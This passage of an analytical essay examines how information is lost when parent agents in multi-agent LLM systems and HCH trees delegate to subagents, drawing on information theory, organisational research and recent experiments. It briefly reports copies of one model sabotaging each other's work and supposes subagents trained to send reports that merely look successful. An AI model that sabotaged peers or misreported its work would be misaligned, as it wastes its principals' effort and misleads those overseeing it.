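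The defenders are right that redundancy can get around the reading limit, but the nodes read 60,000 words in total to compare 10,000 words of reports. They also need the parent's original question to know which connections are important. Even then, they can all still miss a connection that depends on three reports from three different groups.

Redundancy helps less when nobody has asked the right question. Suppose none of the twenty children was told to check what happens to users who are already logged in when the new code goes live. Comparing their reports more thoroughly is unlikely to reveal the omission. The parent could ask five more children to list the questions it should ask, which at 100 words each would add only two minutes of reading. If each child has an even chance of missing the key question, independently of the others, all five will miss it about 3% of the time.

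But the nodes in HCH are copies of one person, and subagents often run on the same model. If the vital question falls in a shared blind spot one time in five, it will be missing from every list at least 20% of the time, however many lists there are. Using different people or models would help, as long as their blind spots differ.

The parent must then recognize the vital question, which is often easier than thinking of it. A programmer who reads "what about users who are already logged in?" will probably see the point at once. The sceptics' argument is strongest where recognition is much harder, as in Ought's example of a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook. A parent that hasn't learned the subject may be unable to tell the one useful suggestion from nineteen useless ones.

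The same budget limits requests for clarification. If all twenty children send a 25-word query and the parent types a 25-word answer to each, the exchange takes 14 and a half minutes. With three combining nodes it takes about two minutes, but those nodes have to answer their own children's queries by guessing what the parent meant. A child also has to notice that a question is ambiguous before it can ask. Software engineers often build the wrong thing even when their manager has explained the whole problem and they could have asked questions at any time.

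The parent can therefore delegate most of its work to other nodes, including comparing reports and much of the search for questions. Knowing what it wants and recognizing a good suggestion are harder to delegate. The defenders also concede that their case is weaker when someone has to pay for the tree. In the example, comparing the reports properly takes more nodes than producing them did.

The experiment by Żywot and colleagues can't settle whether a parent can delegate its planning, because their orchestrator always made its own plan. A fairly simple extension would add a subagent that only proposes subquestions, and leave the orchestrator's own reasoning switched off. If the GAIA score then rose from 13 to about 23, that would be good evidence that a parent can delegate its planning, at least on questions like GAIA's.

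## What is lost when a child reports to its parent

A child's report is usually much shorter than the material behind it, so the child has to leave things out. Information theory has a general result about this, the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer to the parent's question, C everything the child has read and worked out, and M the report it writes from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

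Here I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The child can lose information about Y when it writes the report, but rewording or summarizing cannot add any that was not already in C.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use the inequality to argue against splitting up the work. A single model that has all of C could write M itself and then do whatever the parent would have done with it, so it should do at least as well. The argument is valid but assumes that the single model makes full use of its context. *PACE* (2026) adds that the result applies only if both arrangements get the same reasoning budget and a long context doesn't make the model reason worse.

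*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models this trade-off. A single agent's context grows with every step, which can make each step more likely to fail. A team avoids this by starting each piece of work from a short summary, but it incurs a "handoff tax" for whatever the summary leaves out. The tax is zero if the summary contains everything the next agent needs. *Orchestra-o1* (2026) proves a theorem in favour of delegation, but the proof assumes that the orchestrator combines its subagents' evidence without losing anything relevant. Neither theorem settles which arrangement is better, because each assumes away a drawback of the arrangement it favours.

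The inequality also doesn't account for the work a child does. When a child multiplies 300 by 5019, its answer adds no information to the question, but it is what the parent wanted. The inequality is only about Y, so a child can safely discard nearly everything it read if what it discards is irrelevant to the parent's question. The danger is that the child is answering a narrower question than the parent's, as the security child does in the code review.

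### Accurate reports that contain nothing useful

In an example from *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026), one agent knows which of two types of connector a customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. Both types are equally likely, so each agent correctly reports a 50% chance of a match, whichever type it knows about. The parent learns nothing from these two reports. If the agents had named the connectors, the parent would have known for certain whether they matched.

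Chu and Shen define the reporting loss as

Δ_P = R\*(P\*) − R\*(U) = I(Y; U | S, P\*)

Y is the yes-or-no outcome, U is all the private evidence, S is the shared information, and P\* is the list of probabilities the agents would report if they made no mistakes. R\* is the lowest average log loss achievable with S and the information in brackets. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the actual outcome. The right-hand side is the information about the outcome that remains in the private evidence after the parent has seen S and the reports.

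In the connector example, the best forecast from the reports is 50%, which has a log loss of log 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A forecast from the facts themselves has zero loss. The reporting loss is therefore 0.69 nats, or one bit, the whole answer to a yes-or-no question. Better children can't reduce this loss, because the formula already assumes that their reports are perfect. To reduce it, the children would have to report something other than a probability.

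Sometimes a parent can combine its children's reports correctly using only probabilities. In Chu and Shen's monitoring task, three agents each have a private sensor that correctly indicates 70% of the time whether a machine is faulty, and all three see a shared inspection. Suppose the inspection is right 75% of the time, and all four readings indicate a fault. Each agent multiplies odds of 3 from the inspection by 7/3 from its sensor to get 7 to 1, so it reports 87.5%. Multiplying the three agents' odds gives 343 to 1, but this counts the inspection three times. Dividing by 3² removes the two extra counts and leaves about 38 to 1, or 97%, the same as if one person had seen all four readings.

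With Qwen3.5 models of 9 and 27 billion parameters, this corrected pooling gave the right probability in all 32 cases. Its average log loss was 0.440, compared with 0.514 for averaging the reports and 0.560 for multiplying the odds without the correction. The method works because the sensors' errors are independent and the parent knows what information its children share.

The compatibility task is a harder version of the connector example. An order and a product each have a connector type, a capacity and a temperature rating, and the product is suitable only if the connectors match and its capacity and temperature rating are high enough. Corrected pooling got 44 of 60 cases right. When a fixed rule forwarded the specifications instead, the model that read them got all 60 right. The Qwen models had reported exactly the right probabilities, so the errors in pooling came from the report format.

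Pooling was right 73% of the time, only slightly better than ignoring the children. Only 18 of the 64 possible combinations are compatible, so a parent that always answered "incompatible" would be right 72% of the time. The probabilities did help the parent judge how confident to be.

Chu and Shen also checked whether the formula predicts the size of the penalty. They gave each of two agents a noisy sensor reading and half of a code that was informative only when combined with the other half. In nine settings, with reporting losses from 0 to 0.69 nats, the larger Qwen model's penalty for pooling was within 0.02 nats of the prediction. The prediction did not hold reliably for the smaller model because it made too many mistakes in estimating probabilities and in reading the full evidence.

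Code review is more like the compatibility task than the sensor task, because whether five copies of a login check are acceptable depends on facts about security and design together. A parent that asked each child only for a verdict or a confidence score could receive four accurate replies and still be unable to discover the problem.

### Choosing what to send

A child that forwards facts has to decide which ones to send. In Chu and Shen's lookup task, one agent has a manual that lists whether a machine needs service for each of K error codes, and another agent knows which code has come up. If the first agent writes without knowing the code, it must send on the order of K bits to be reliable, since any entry might be the one needed. If the second agent sends the code first, that message takes log₂ K bits, rounded up, and the reply takes one more. With 64 codes, the exchange takes 7 bits instead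 of roughly 64.

The experiment allowed 64 tokens of messages (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). When the manual holder didn't know the code, a fixed rule sent the first seven entries. These included the right one in only 29 of 100 cases, so the reader had to guess in the rest, and it got 74 right overall. When the manual holder heard the code first, both Qwen models got all 100 right. When the models chose which entries to send without knowing the code, they did worse than the fixed rule, scoring 66 and 69, because they sent fewer entries than would fit.

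The fixed rule also scored 100 if everyone knew the code from the start. A tree can therefore avoid the problem whenever the parent can specify what it needs. That is harder when the importance of one child's detail depends on what its sibling finds. The parent could get the detail by asking a follow-up question, but only if it suspects there is something to ask.

Chu and Shen also tried a more compact format, writing the whole manual as a string of hexadecimal digits, each standing for four entries. Manuals of 16 and 64 entries then fit within the 64-token limit, and the reader got all 50 sampled cases right even though the manual holder was never told the code. Much of the apparent benefit of asking first had come from the agents' wasteful way of listing entries.

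Length limits can make a child leave out information it would otherwise have sent. In one version of the compatibility task, the agents wrote in turn, and the first had a limit of 21 tokens and a guideline to include at most two facts. Three facts were relevant, and all three would have fit in 19 tokens. The larger model left out the order's temperature requirement in 40 of its 60 transcripts and got 53 cases right. The smaller model left it out in 46 and got 50 right. A needed fact was missing in every case they got wrong. An engineer who tells every subagent to reply in two bullet points risks the same kind of omission.

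### Misreading a complete report

The parent can also get the answer wrong even when it receives everything it needs. With a manual of 1,024 entries, the hexadecimal version fit within 256 tokens and arrived complete, but the larger Qwen model answered 22 of 25 cases correctly. When Chu and Shen raised its reasoning limit from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, it got all 25 right. The sample is small, but the messages were identical in both runs, so missing information can't explain the three errors.

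Asking for the code first also produced 25 correct answers and needed only 28 tokens of messages. However, it used about eight times as much computation in total, because the agents reasoned at length before writing their messages. The length of a report is therefore a poor guide to how much computation it took to produce.

Models may fail to detect that a message is incomplete. The smaller Qwen model sometimes sent an empty message when it should have named the code. It made 18 errors in the two arrangements where agents took turns, all in cases where the code never reached the reader. In 17 of them, the reader answered with complete certainty. Gemma, a small Google model, left out the code in 32 of 50 exchanges. It got 35 cases right when it was supposed to ask first, and 37 when the fixed rule sent entries instead.

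Chu and Shen call the three requirements sufficiency (the report's format can hold what the parent needs), selection (the child chooses the right facts) and utilization (the parent uses those facts correctly). To tell which one had failed, they gave the same model all the evidence directly and compared its answers, then checked which facts the messages had contained. An engineer could test a failed code review the same way, by giving the parent everything the children read. If the parent still misses the login problem, longer reports probably won't help.

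*AppSci-Bench* (2026) similarly classifies failures in the opposite direction, from parent to child. Its orchestrator delegates programming to a subagent that sees only the instructions the orchestrator writes. If the program must use a particular field name and the orchestrator drops it while paraphrasing, the subagent can't recover it. The benchmark separates these cases from those where the orchestrator never obtained the name and those where the subagent had the name but still made a mistake.

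Chu and Shen used artificial tasks with exact answers, and a program copied the selected facts without changing them. Agents that write ordinary prose can also distort a fact while passing it on, so the experiments leave out this common kind of loss.

### Loss over several levels

In a deeper tree, each node on the way up rewrites what it receives. Suppose each rewrite keeps a particular detail with probability 0.9. The detail then survives three rewrites with probability 0.9³, or 73%, and nine with probability 0.9⁹, or 39%. For it to survive nine rewrites 90% of the time, each would have to keep it about 98.8% of the time. Connecting two findings requires both to arrive, which happens only 53% of the time if each goes through three separate rewrites.

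This assumes that the relays drop details independently and that every detail has the same chance of surviving, and neither is likely. Suppose half of all details always survive and the other half survive each relay 80% of the time. The first relay still keeps 90% on average, but 57% of details now survive all nine relays instead of 39%. If the same model runs every node, it will probably treat the same details as important at each level, so a detail that survives the first summary is more likely to survive the next. But a second branch that finds the same detail is a poor backup, because it will tend to drop the detail when the first branch does.

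Length limits make a detail less likely to survive a relay near the root. A parent that combines seven 500-word reports into one of the same length keeps about 70 words from each, and if the next parent up does the same, about 10 words of each original report remain. A minor detail with a 90% chance of surviving the first relay may have a much smaller chance of surviving the second.

Economists have used the same arithmetic to explain why firms don't grow without limit. In Williamson's *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), a subordinate fulfils a fraction α of a superior's intentions, so in a firm with n levels, a fraction α^(n−1) of the top's intentions reaches the bottom. His argument, quoted at length in van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn's *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (2015), covers both information going up and instructions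 coming down. Williamson expected loss even when subordinates fully share their superior's aims, so his model fits a tree of subagents better than theories that depend on self-interest. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) reports such loss among AI agents, where restrictions can disappear or turn into mere cautions when one agent summarizes them for another.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn point out that fewer levels aren't always better. A hundred workers need three levels if each manager handles ten people and four if each handles five, but a manager with five people has more time for each. If α, the share of a manager's intentions that reaches the next level down, is 0.90 with ten subordinates, 81% of the top manager's intentions reach the workers. Halving the group size is an improvement only if it raises α above about 0.93. Similarly, adding a layer of combining nodes so that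 the parent has less to read helps only if each report then keeps enough extra information to make up for the loss at the added layer.

Marris and Mueller disputed the model in 1980, arguing that with effective monitoring, organizations could grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that no amount of monitoring can make a copy more faithful than the original. This is right for a single chain of messages, where it is essentially the data processing inequality. But a parent that monitors its children can use other sources to recover details that one report left out, such as the document a child summarized or a second child's report on it. *Control loss and Fayol's gangplanks* finds that ties between people at the same level may also limit the loss.

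Williamson based his assumption about loss on experiments by Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few steps, and some opinions turned into their opposites, although the participants often thought they had passed on everything important. A drawing of an owl became recognizably a cat after eighteen people had redrawn it in turn. Later experiments using this method have mostly had similar results. But Schachter and Burdick (1955), in *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, planted a rumour outside the laboratory and found no distortion. People there may have been able to hear it from several sources and ask questions.

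A chain of subagents is like Bartlett's chains of people in that each node may receive only one version of a finding. But a model has the text in front of it and can copy a name or number exactly, while Bartlett's participants had to rely on memory. His results are good evidence that people overestimate how faithfully they pass things on, but can't provide a value for α in a tree of models.

People also withhold information deliberately. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn assume in their simulation that subordinates are completely honest, and note that the loss would be greater otherwise. Deliberate withholding probably matters less in a tree, because a subagent has no job to protect. It could still arise if training rewarded models for reports that merely looked successful.

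### What filtering saves

Discarding information is also one of the main reasons to use children. Anthropic describes a customer-support agent that has to look up an order while diagnosing a technical fault. The order history adds more than 2,000 tokens, but the agent needs only 50 to 100 of them, for details such as the order's status and purchase date. If a subagent reads the history and returns only those details, at least 95% of the text never reaches the parent, which can then focus on the fault without its answer getting any worse.

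Anthropic recommends separate contexts mainly for subtasks that generate over 1,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant, and that have clear criteria for what to extract. The second condition seems harder to meet. A parent can list the fields it wants from an order history, but nobody can list in advance everything in a security review that might affect the architecture. Anthropic also warns of a "telephone game" when separate agents plan, write, test and review the same piece of software. Each handoff loses some of the reasons behind earlier decisions, and in one experiment the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself.

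When the parent can't specify every detail it needs, the child can include the evidence behind its conclusions. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. Its subagents can pause during a task and ask the orchestrator for different tools, more context or a revised goal. Each message contains the subagent's status, a request, and the important tool outputs that serve as evidence for the request. The researchers removed one of these parts at a time and measured success on GAIA2, a benchmark in which circumstances can change while an agent is working. Every removal lowered the score, and removing the evidence lowered it most. Feng and colleagues explain that without it, the orchestrator could no longer judge whether a subagent's report was reliable.

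In one of their examples, from the older GAIA benchmark, a subagent had to find the 2020 population estimate for Greenland that Wikipedia gave on 1 January 2021. After more than twenty searches, it had found only figures for later years. It reported this and asked for access to old versions of the page. The orchestrator gave it a tool for running code and an example of how to query the page's history, and the subagent found the figure, 56,081. If it had reported only that it couldn't find the population, the orchestrator might have given up or repeated the search.

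The test of message parts averaged only two runs for each removal, and the messages include requests for help as well as finished reports, so it is indirect evidence about what a final report should contain. Its result is consistent with Chu and Shen's finding that a conclusion can be accurate and still leave the parent without the facts it needs. The evidence in a child's report may also contain details whose importance the child couldn't have known. If the security child added one line listing the files in which it found the login check, the parent could see from the five file names that there were five copies.

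## Passing a finding to a sibling, or connecting the siblings

Suppose the security child does add that line, so its report names the five files that contain the login check. The architecture child still doesn't have this information. By the time the parent identifies the duplication as relevant to the design, the architecture child has usually sent its report and shut down.

### Getting the finding across

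The finding can get stuck at any stage. The parent asked the security child about vulnerabilities, so the child may regard the number of copies as background and leave it out. Nothing prompts the parent to look for a connection, because both reports seem finished. In the orchestrator pattern, the architecture child can no longer answer, but workers in what Anthropic calls an agent team stay alive across many assignments and keep what they have learned.

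Anthropic's complaint about an information bottleneck applies to the whole route from one sibling through the parent to another. With more capacity, the parent could pass on more messages, but it might still misjudge which ones matter to which sibling.

One sceptic of factored cognition compares a worker in such a tree to someone who comes to a meeting, presents a report and leaves. In a real meeting, people mostly sit quietly and speak up when a colleague proposes something they have already tried. A security engineer who stayed in the room would object on hearing that the new design omits the central login service. In the tree, that engineer has left, so the parent has to notice the conflict from a report whose author didn't know the login service would matter.

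But leaving early saves a lot of time. If four people each present to a chair for ten minutes and everyone stays, the meeting takes 200 person-minutes. If each presenter meets the chair alone, it takes 80. With twenty presenters, the totals are 4,200 and 400. Calling people back only when someone needs them would keep most of the saving.

The parent could also wait for the security report before it starts the architecture check. If each check takes ten minutes, running them in sequence always takes 20. Running them side by side takes ten, plus another ten whenever the parent has to ask about the architecture again. The sequence is slower on average, but the architecture child gets the security report without anyone having to notice a connection. Reports only pass forward, though, so if all four checks run in sequence, the last child sees three reports and the first sees none.

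Ought has sketched a scheme in which no worker needs to stay after replying. The program keeps every workspace, and anyone can improve it later. If a worker changes the security reply, the program marks the parent's workspace as stale, and a new worker reopens it. If that worker rewrites the architecture question, the architecture workspace becomes stale too. Corrections can spread through the tree in small steps this way, but the security correction reaches architecture only if the worker who reopens the parent's workspace sees that it matters there.

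### Four ways to pass it on

Once the parent has seen the connection, it has several options, two of which use pointers. Ought introduced pointers to handle data too large for any worker to read, such as a list of a million elements that needs sorting. The sender marks part of a message, and the recipient sees only a label in its place. The recipient can open the label to read the marked part, or pass it on unopened.

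In the table, a call is one message to a worker and the worker's reply. The calls in each row happen one after another, so their number also measures the delay.

| What the parent does | Calls | What the architecture child has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizes the finding in a new question | 1 | The parent's paraphrase |
| Attaches a pointer to the security report | 1 | The whole report |
| Questions the security child again, then passes on the reply | 2 | A paraphrase that includes a detail missing from the report |
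| Attaches a pointer to the security child | 1 + k | Replies to k questions of its own |

A summary is fine when the parent knows what matters. "Five services have their own copy of the login check, and two copies are faulty" is probably all the architecture child needs. If the parent only suspects a connection, its summary may leave out the detail that would have confirmed the connection.

If the parent gives a child a pointer to a sibling's report, the parent doesn't have to understand the finding or even read it. Copying the whole report into the question would convey the same text, but the child would then have to read all of it. With pointers, the parent also doesn't have to notice that one child's finding matters to another. After the first round, it could use four more calls to send each of its four children pointers to the other three reports and ask whether anything in them changes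 the child's answer. If every child opens all three reports, both children in each of the six pairs check their reports against each other, and they know their subjects better than a combining node would.

The method gets harder with more children. With twenty, each child would receive pointers to 19 reports, which total 9,500 words if each report is 500 words long. A person would need 38 minutes to read them all, so the children would have to choose reports by title, and a child thinking about dependencies might skip one titled "Login security".

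Neither a summary nor a pointer to the report can supply a detail that the security child never wrote down. If the child reports only that two services accept expired logins, the parent has to ask whether the other three have their own copies of the check. A late question can be very precise, as in Chu and Shen's lookup task, but the parent has to think to ask it.

The last option lets the architecture child come up with the questions. It can identify which facts about the login check would change its verdict, and the security child has those facts. If the architecture child has three questions and asks the security child directly, there are four calls, and the parent reads one reply. If every question and answer goes through the parent, there are seven calls: three to the security child and four to the architecture child, which returns three questions and then a verdict. The parent handles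 all seven replies and can distort any of them.

Direct contact between siblings leaves the parent less well informed, because it receives a revised verdict but not the conversation behind it. The conversation remains on record in the children's workspaces, where the parent can read it if it has time.

### Strong HCH and the parent's monopoly

In plain HCH, the parent can only write or copy text into a new question. Strong HCH makes the other options possible. In Ought's version, creating a worker and sending it a message are separate actions. The parent creates a security child and gets a pointer to it, @1. The parent then sends @1 a question and gets back an answer and a second pointer, @2, to the same child with the exchange in its memory. A follow-up question to @2 produces @3, and so on. Messages can contain these pointers, so the parent can give @2 to the architecture child.

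All the versions remain available. If the architecture child questions @2, it creates its own @3 and leaves the parent's @2 unchanged. The parent can still ask @2 something else, but that version of the security child won't have seen the architecture child's questions. If those questions lead the security child to a better understanding of the problem, the parent benefits only if someone passes it the newer pointer.

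People can't work like this, because nobody can return to an earlier state of mind and answer a different question from there. Ought works around this by giving each message to a different person, who reads the workspace and continues from the notes in it. Anything the previous person understood but didn't write down is lost. A language model comes much closer to the ideal, since a program can save the text the model has processed and restart it from the same point any number of times.

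Once the architecture child has @2, the parent no longer controls what passes between the two siblings. The architecture child can ask anything and can give the pointer to its own children. This closes the structural hole, at least in one direction. The security child can reply, but it can't start a conversation unless a message includes a pointer back to the architecture child. The parent's constraint, as sociologists measure it, has risen, although the parent still decides whether to grant the pointer and what to do with the answer.

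Ought keeps siblings apart so that a worker affects nothing except through its reply. This change mostly preserves that property, because questioning one version of a worker doesn't alter the version anyone else is using. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorses as a reasonable account of his views, defines strong HCH more permissively. It lets workers communicate directly and also read and write to a shared memory, where one worker's edit can again disrupt another's calculation.

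Follow-up questions could also lead a parent not to split the question at all. If it can return to the same child as often as it likes, it can hand over the whole problem and keep asking for more progress. That might work well, but it would be one worker thinking for a long time while another looks on. The tree was attractive for alignment because every step was small and visible, and much of that advantage would be lost. A designer could tell parents not to do this, or limit the number of follow-up questions, but would lose some of the extra ability the questions provide.

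### Resuming a child with its memory intact

Yao's MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), tested a parent that could go back to its subagents. For each of 423 specifications, the task was to write a program and a proof that it meets the specification in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The parent proposed strategies, and its subagents searched Lean's mathematical library and submitted attempts. The parent and subagents shared a budget of 50 calls to GPT-5.4 per specification.

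In the first design, subagents worked for up to five turns and then returned a short account of what they had tried. The parent could save a partial proof and send out new subagents to continue it. This design solved 67.8% of the specifications. The new subagents had the partial proof and the parent's advice but none of the earlier search results, so they spent much of their time searching again. First-round subagents made 11.5 searches for every attempt they submitted, compared with 5.3 for a single agent.

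Yao then let the parent resume old subagents, and the score fell slightly, to 66.4%. The resumed subagents searched even more than new ones. Yao suggests this was because the parent's advice named useful results that other subagents had found, and the resumed subagents looked them up. If so, the parent relayed the names of findings between siblings without their content.

A second design saved each subagent's full transcript. The parent ran one subagent for up to ten turns. If the subagent failed, the parent could resume it from where it had stopped or start a new one with an empty context. This design solved 81.8%. In the final design, new subagents usually began with the transcript of an earlier one, plus fresh advice, and the score rose to 88.2%. The table shows what happened in the second round, after the first subagent had failed.

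| Subagent in the second round | Cases | Solved | Average library searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, with an empty context | 95 | 17.9% | 15.1 |
| Resumed, same design | 62 | 38.7% | 2.3 |
| New, usually with an earlier transcript | 100 | 18.0% | 7.0 |
| Resumed, final design | 70 | 48.6% | 1.3 |

Resumed subagents succeeded more than twice as often, but this exaggerates the benefit of memory because the parent chose which subagents to resume and, as Yao points out, was more likely to pick those already close to a proof. The two rows for new subagents give a fairer comparison. An inherited transcript halved the searching and cut the average number of turns from 7.8 to 5.7, but it didn't make success in that round any more likely. The main benefit was probably the budget it saved for later rounds. The final design also changed the instructions to advise the parent to build on saved transcripts,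 so the transcripts may not explain the whole improvement in the overall score.

A single agent with the same 50 calls and no parent solved 95.0%. On the hardest group of 62 specifications, it solved 87.1% and the final tree solved 72.6%, although the tree was ahead for much of the comparison at equal token use. Yao attributes the tree's early lead to the parent's ability to switch strategies, and its later lag to the interruptions that come with each of the parent's decisions.

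These subagents all worked on the same proof, so the experiment is more informative about questioning a child again than about passing a finding between children with different jobs. Lean also gave the parent a conclusive check on whether a proof was correct. In a code review, the parent would have to choose which child to question again without such a check.

### What human brokers do with the gap

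Simmel's *tertius gaudens* profits from the division between two others. In more recent research, a broker can keep the parties apart, as a *tertius separans*, or bring them together, as a *tertius iungens* (the third who joins). Kwon and colleagues prefer "separans" to "gaudens" for the first role because a broker can also profit from joining people.

A broker can keep two sides apart without deceiving them, either by carrying information between them or by handling matters so that they never need to meet. A parent in a plain tree does both. Kwon and colleagues give the example of a Federal Reserve Bank through which a city's smaller banks settle their transactions. *Brokerage as a process* (Obstfeld, Borgatti and Davis, 2014) lists the "conduit" as an orientation separate from profiting and joining, which fits a parent that relays findings without trying to benefit itself.

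A broker can join two parties briefly, by introducing them and then becoming less important, or in a sustained way, by staying on to coordinate. A parent that gives the architecture child a pointer to its sibling is making an introduction. If the parent then waits for a revised verdict and writes the review, its role is closer to sustained joining.

David Obstfeld (2005) introduced the idea of the third who joins in a study of engineers and other professionals designing a car in Detroit. According to AcaWiki's summary of the study, 152 of the 440 professionals in one division answered a survey about their habits, their contacts and their part in 73 innovations. People were more involved in innovation if they were more inclined to connect others, and also if their contacts already knew each other. The second finding is the opposite of what one might expect from Burt's work. Obstfeld argues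 that gaps are good for finding ideas, but carrying them out takes people who will work together. The survey can't establish which came first, because someone deeply involved in a new braking system, for example, has many reasons to introduce colleagues to each other.

Quintane and Carnabuci (2016), in *How Do Brokers Broker?*, used email records from a medium-sized, knowledge-intensive organization to study how brokers behaved, and repeated the analysis in a second study. Brokers often passed information between short-term contacts, and they tended to remain the intermediary when they did, more so than people in dense networks. They were also more likely than others to help long-standing contacts exchange information directly. The same person may therefore keep some contacts apart and connect others. *Not all bridges are equal* (2025) likewise describes researchers in identical network positions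 whose success with innovation differed greatly depending on whether they actively connected others.

A subagent that shuts down after one report is a very short-term contact, so a parent that behaved like these brokers would stay between its subagents, though this is little evidence about whether it should. Kwon and colleagues report that keeping contacts separate helps in getting new information, while joining them helps in integrating diverse ideas and putting them into practice. In a tree of agents, this would favour keeping the subagents apart while they investigate and connecting them when the parent starts to combine their findings.

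Staying in the middle also strains people. In *The Strain of Spanning Structural Holes*, Jung Won Lee, Eric Quintane and colleagues examined five months of email among 1,536 employees of a South American university. They looked for cases in which A wrote to B and B wrote to C within 24 hours. They counted the gap between A and C as closed if the two exchanged an email within another 24 hours, and as open otherwise. They scored each person in B's position by subtracting closed cases from open ones and dividing by the total, so someone with 30 open cases and 10 closed ones would score 0.5. Because the score records what people did with a gap, it avoids the main problem with using constraint to measure brokerage.

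Employees who left more gaps open reported more burnout, but the correlation was 0.11, so gaps alone account for about 1% of the variation in burnout. In a survey of 242 American employees, keeping people apart predicted burnout on the same day, while joining them did not once the analysis included both behaviors. In an experiment, 273 employees imagined either keeping two colleagues apart, introducing them, or working with two who already knew each other. Burnout averaged 4.75 on a seven-point scale in the first group, 2.51 in the second and 2.35 in the third.

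The experiment has the clearest result but resembles a tree the least, because participants had to imagine deliberately keeping two colleagues apart. The email data can't distinguish someone who does this from a helpful go-between who forwards messages, and the study didn't test whether motives matter. Models also don't get exhausted as people do, but the extra workload may carry over. Lee and colleagues argue that a broker who keeps people apart has more information to process and translate, and in the university data this behaviour was associated with a more demanding job. A parent relaying three questions and answers has the same extra work, which uses up its context.

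### Shared goals and hidden costs

A human broker who introduces two contacts may lose early access to news, influence over the terms they agree, and credit for the result, and the two may no longer need the broker. These losses don't matter to a parent whose only goal is a good answer to its question. It has no reason to withhold a finding or make itself indispensable, so it should connect siblings whenever the improvement in the answer justifies the extra calls and the siblings' loss of independence from each other.

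One participant in a debate about HCH, though sceptical of the scheme overall, made a broader version of this argument. They argued that economic theories of why organizations waste effort mostly depend on members wanting different things, so much of the waste should disappear if every node wants the same thing. Another participant replied that startups with about twenty people still have plenty of trouble coordinating, even though hardly anyone in them seems to be trying to get credit.

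An example from the same debate suggests why. During the pandemic, the members of a shared house spent hours each week negotiating which activities were safe enough. Then they agreed that anyone could do anything, as long as they estimated the risk of infection and paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance. They trusted each other to report honestly both before and after this agreement. The payments helped because people no longer had to understand the details of each other's plans. A single price reflected an activity's risk to the others, and each person could weigh it against how much they wanted to go.

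A tree has the same problem even when everyone has good intentions. The parent may need to find out whether the login flaw affects the other three services, but it can't tell whether the security child could answer from memory or would have to read 40 files. The security child has that information but can't tell how much the answer matters to the architecture verdict. Ought's budgets could give them a common measure. The child could reply that the check would take six more calls, and the parent could compare that with other uses for those calls.

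In HCH, where labour is unlimited, the parent could get a full explanation every time. Real systems can't do this, and direct contact between siblings may save less work than it seems to. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a report on experiments with groups of agents, suggests that conveying context takes an agent about as much work as acting on it. The architecture child could perhaps inspect the login code itself in the time it takes to explain the design well enough for its sibling to help.

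Using one model throughout doesn't guarantee shared goals either. In one of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of the same model each had instructions to rewrite a program on the same server, but in different languages. None knew about the others at first. All the models Anthropic tested soon assumed the other agents were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. Some runs ended in a truce once the agents recognized they had conflicting instructions. A parent can create a milder conflict by telling one child to make the login code as simple as possible and another to make it as secure as possible. Those two children might have a lot to discuss, but they would need to know what the parent wanted overall.

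### Agents that can all talk to each other

Engineers can also let findings bypass the parent. Anthropic describes a message bus, in which agents publish findings by topic and a router delivers them to the agents that have subscribed. The architecture child could subscribe to authentication findings and receive the login flaw that way. But if the router files the finding under the wrong topic, it is lost without an error message. With shared state, all agents read and write to one store, so there is no router to misfile a finding. But the agents may duplicate work or keep responding to each other's notes without progress. Anthropic notes that teams often use an orchestrator for the overall job and a shared store for the part that needs close collaboration.

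Anthropic tested direct contact on a larger scale by giving 45 agents a shared forum and asking them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned its own section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens. The independent agents had to stay in the main directories, and about half of the flaws the group found were outside them. Inside those directories, the two methods found about as many flaws per token. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results, so the independent agents found nine that the connected group missed.

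Finding flaws requires little coordination, since one agent's oversight doesn't spoil another's work, but building a program is harder. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to create a browser-based text fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all shared a forum and a code repository. To add work to the game, an agent submitted a pull request, a proposed change that someone had to merge into the main version.

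The fraction of requests merged fell as the groups grew, most steeply for two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80 agents, these models opened 876 and 980 requests, respectively, and completed few. Their agents often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. The number of pairs of agents that might get in each other's way rises from 45 in a group of 10 to 3,160 in a group of 80.

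Agents running the newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their requests, but mainly by avoiding each other. Anthropic measured how much of the code in each agent's files came from other agents, weighting each file by how much the agent had contributed to it. The figure was typically low for these two models, so each agent had mostly kept to its own part of the game. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a lot of work on shared files. Giving agents a channel to every sibling evidently doesn't ensure that they will use it well, and the differences between models suggest that doing so is a separate skill. The merge rate measures coordination rather than the quality of the games, which were all bad, with baffling interfaces and speeds unsuited to people.

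Anthropic also varied the instructions. One version told the agents to form teams, another specified which teams to form, and a third named one agent as chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. The choice made little difference. But the third version changed only the agents' instructions, not their connections, so the result doesn't show that a parent adds nothing. Every agent could still use the forum and the repository, so the chief spanned no structural holes, whereas an orchestrator's subagents can ask only the orchestrator. A closer test would shut the forum, send every message through the chief, and compare the merge rates at 10 and 80 agents.

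## What a parent can see that its children cannot

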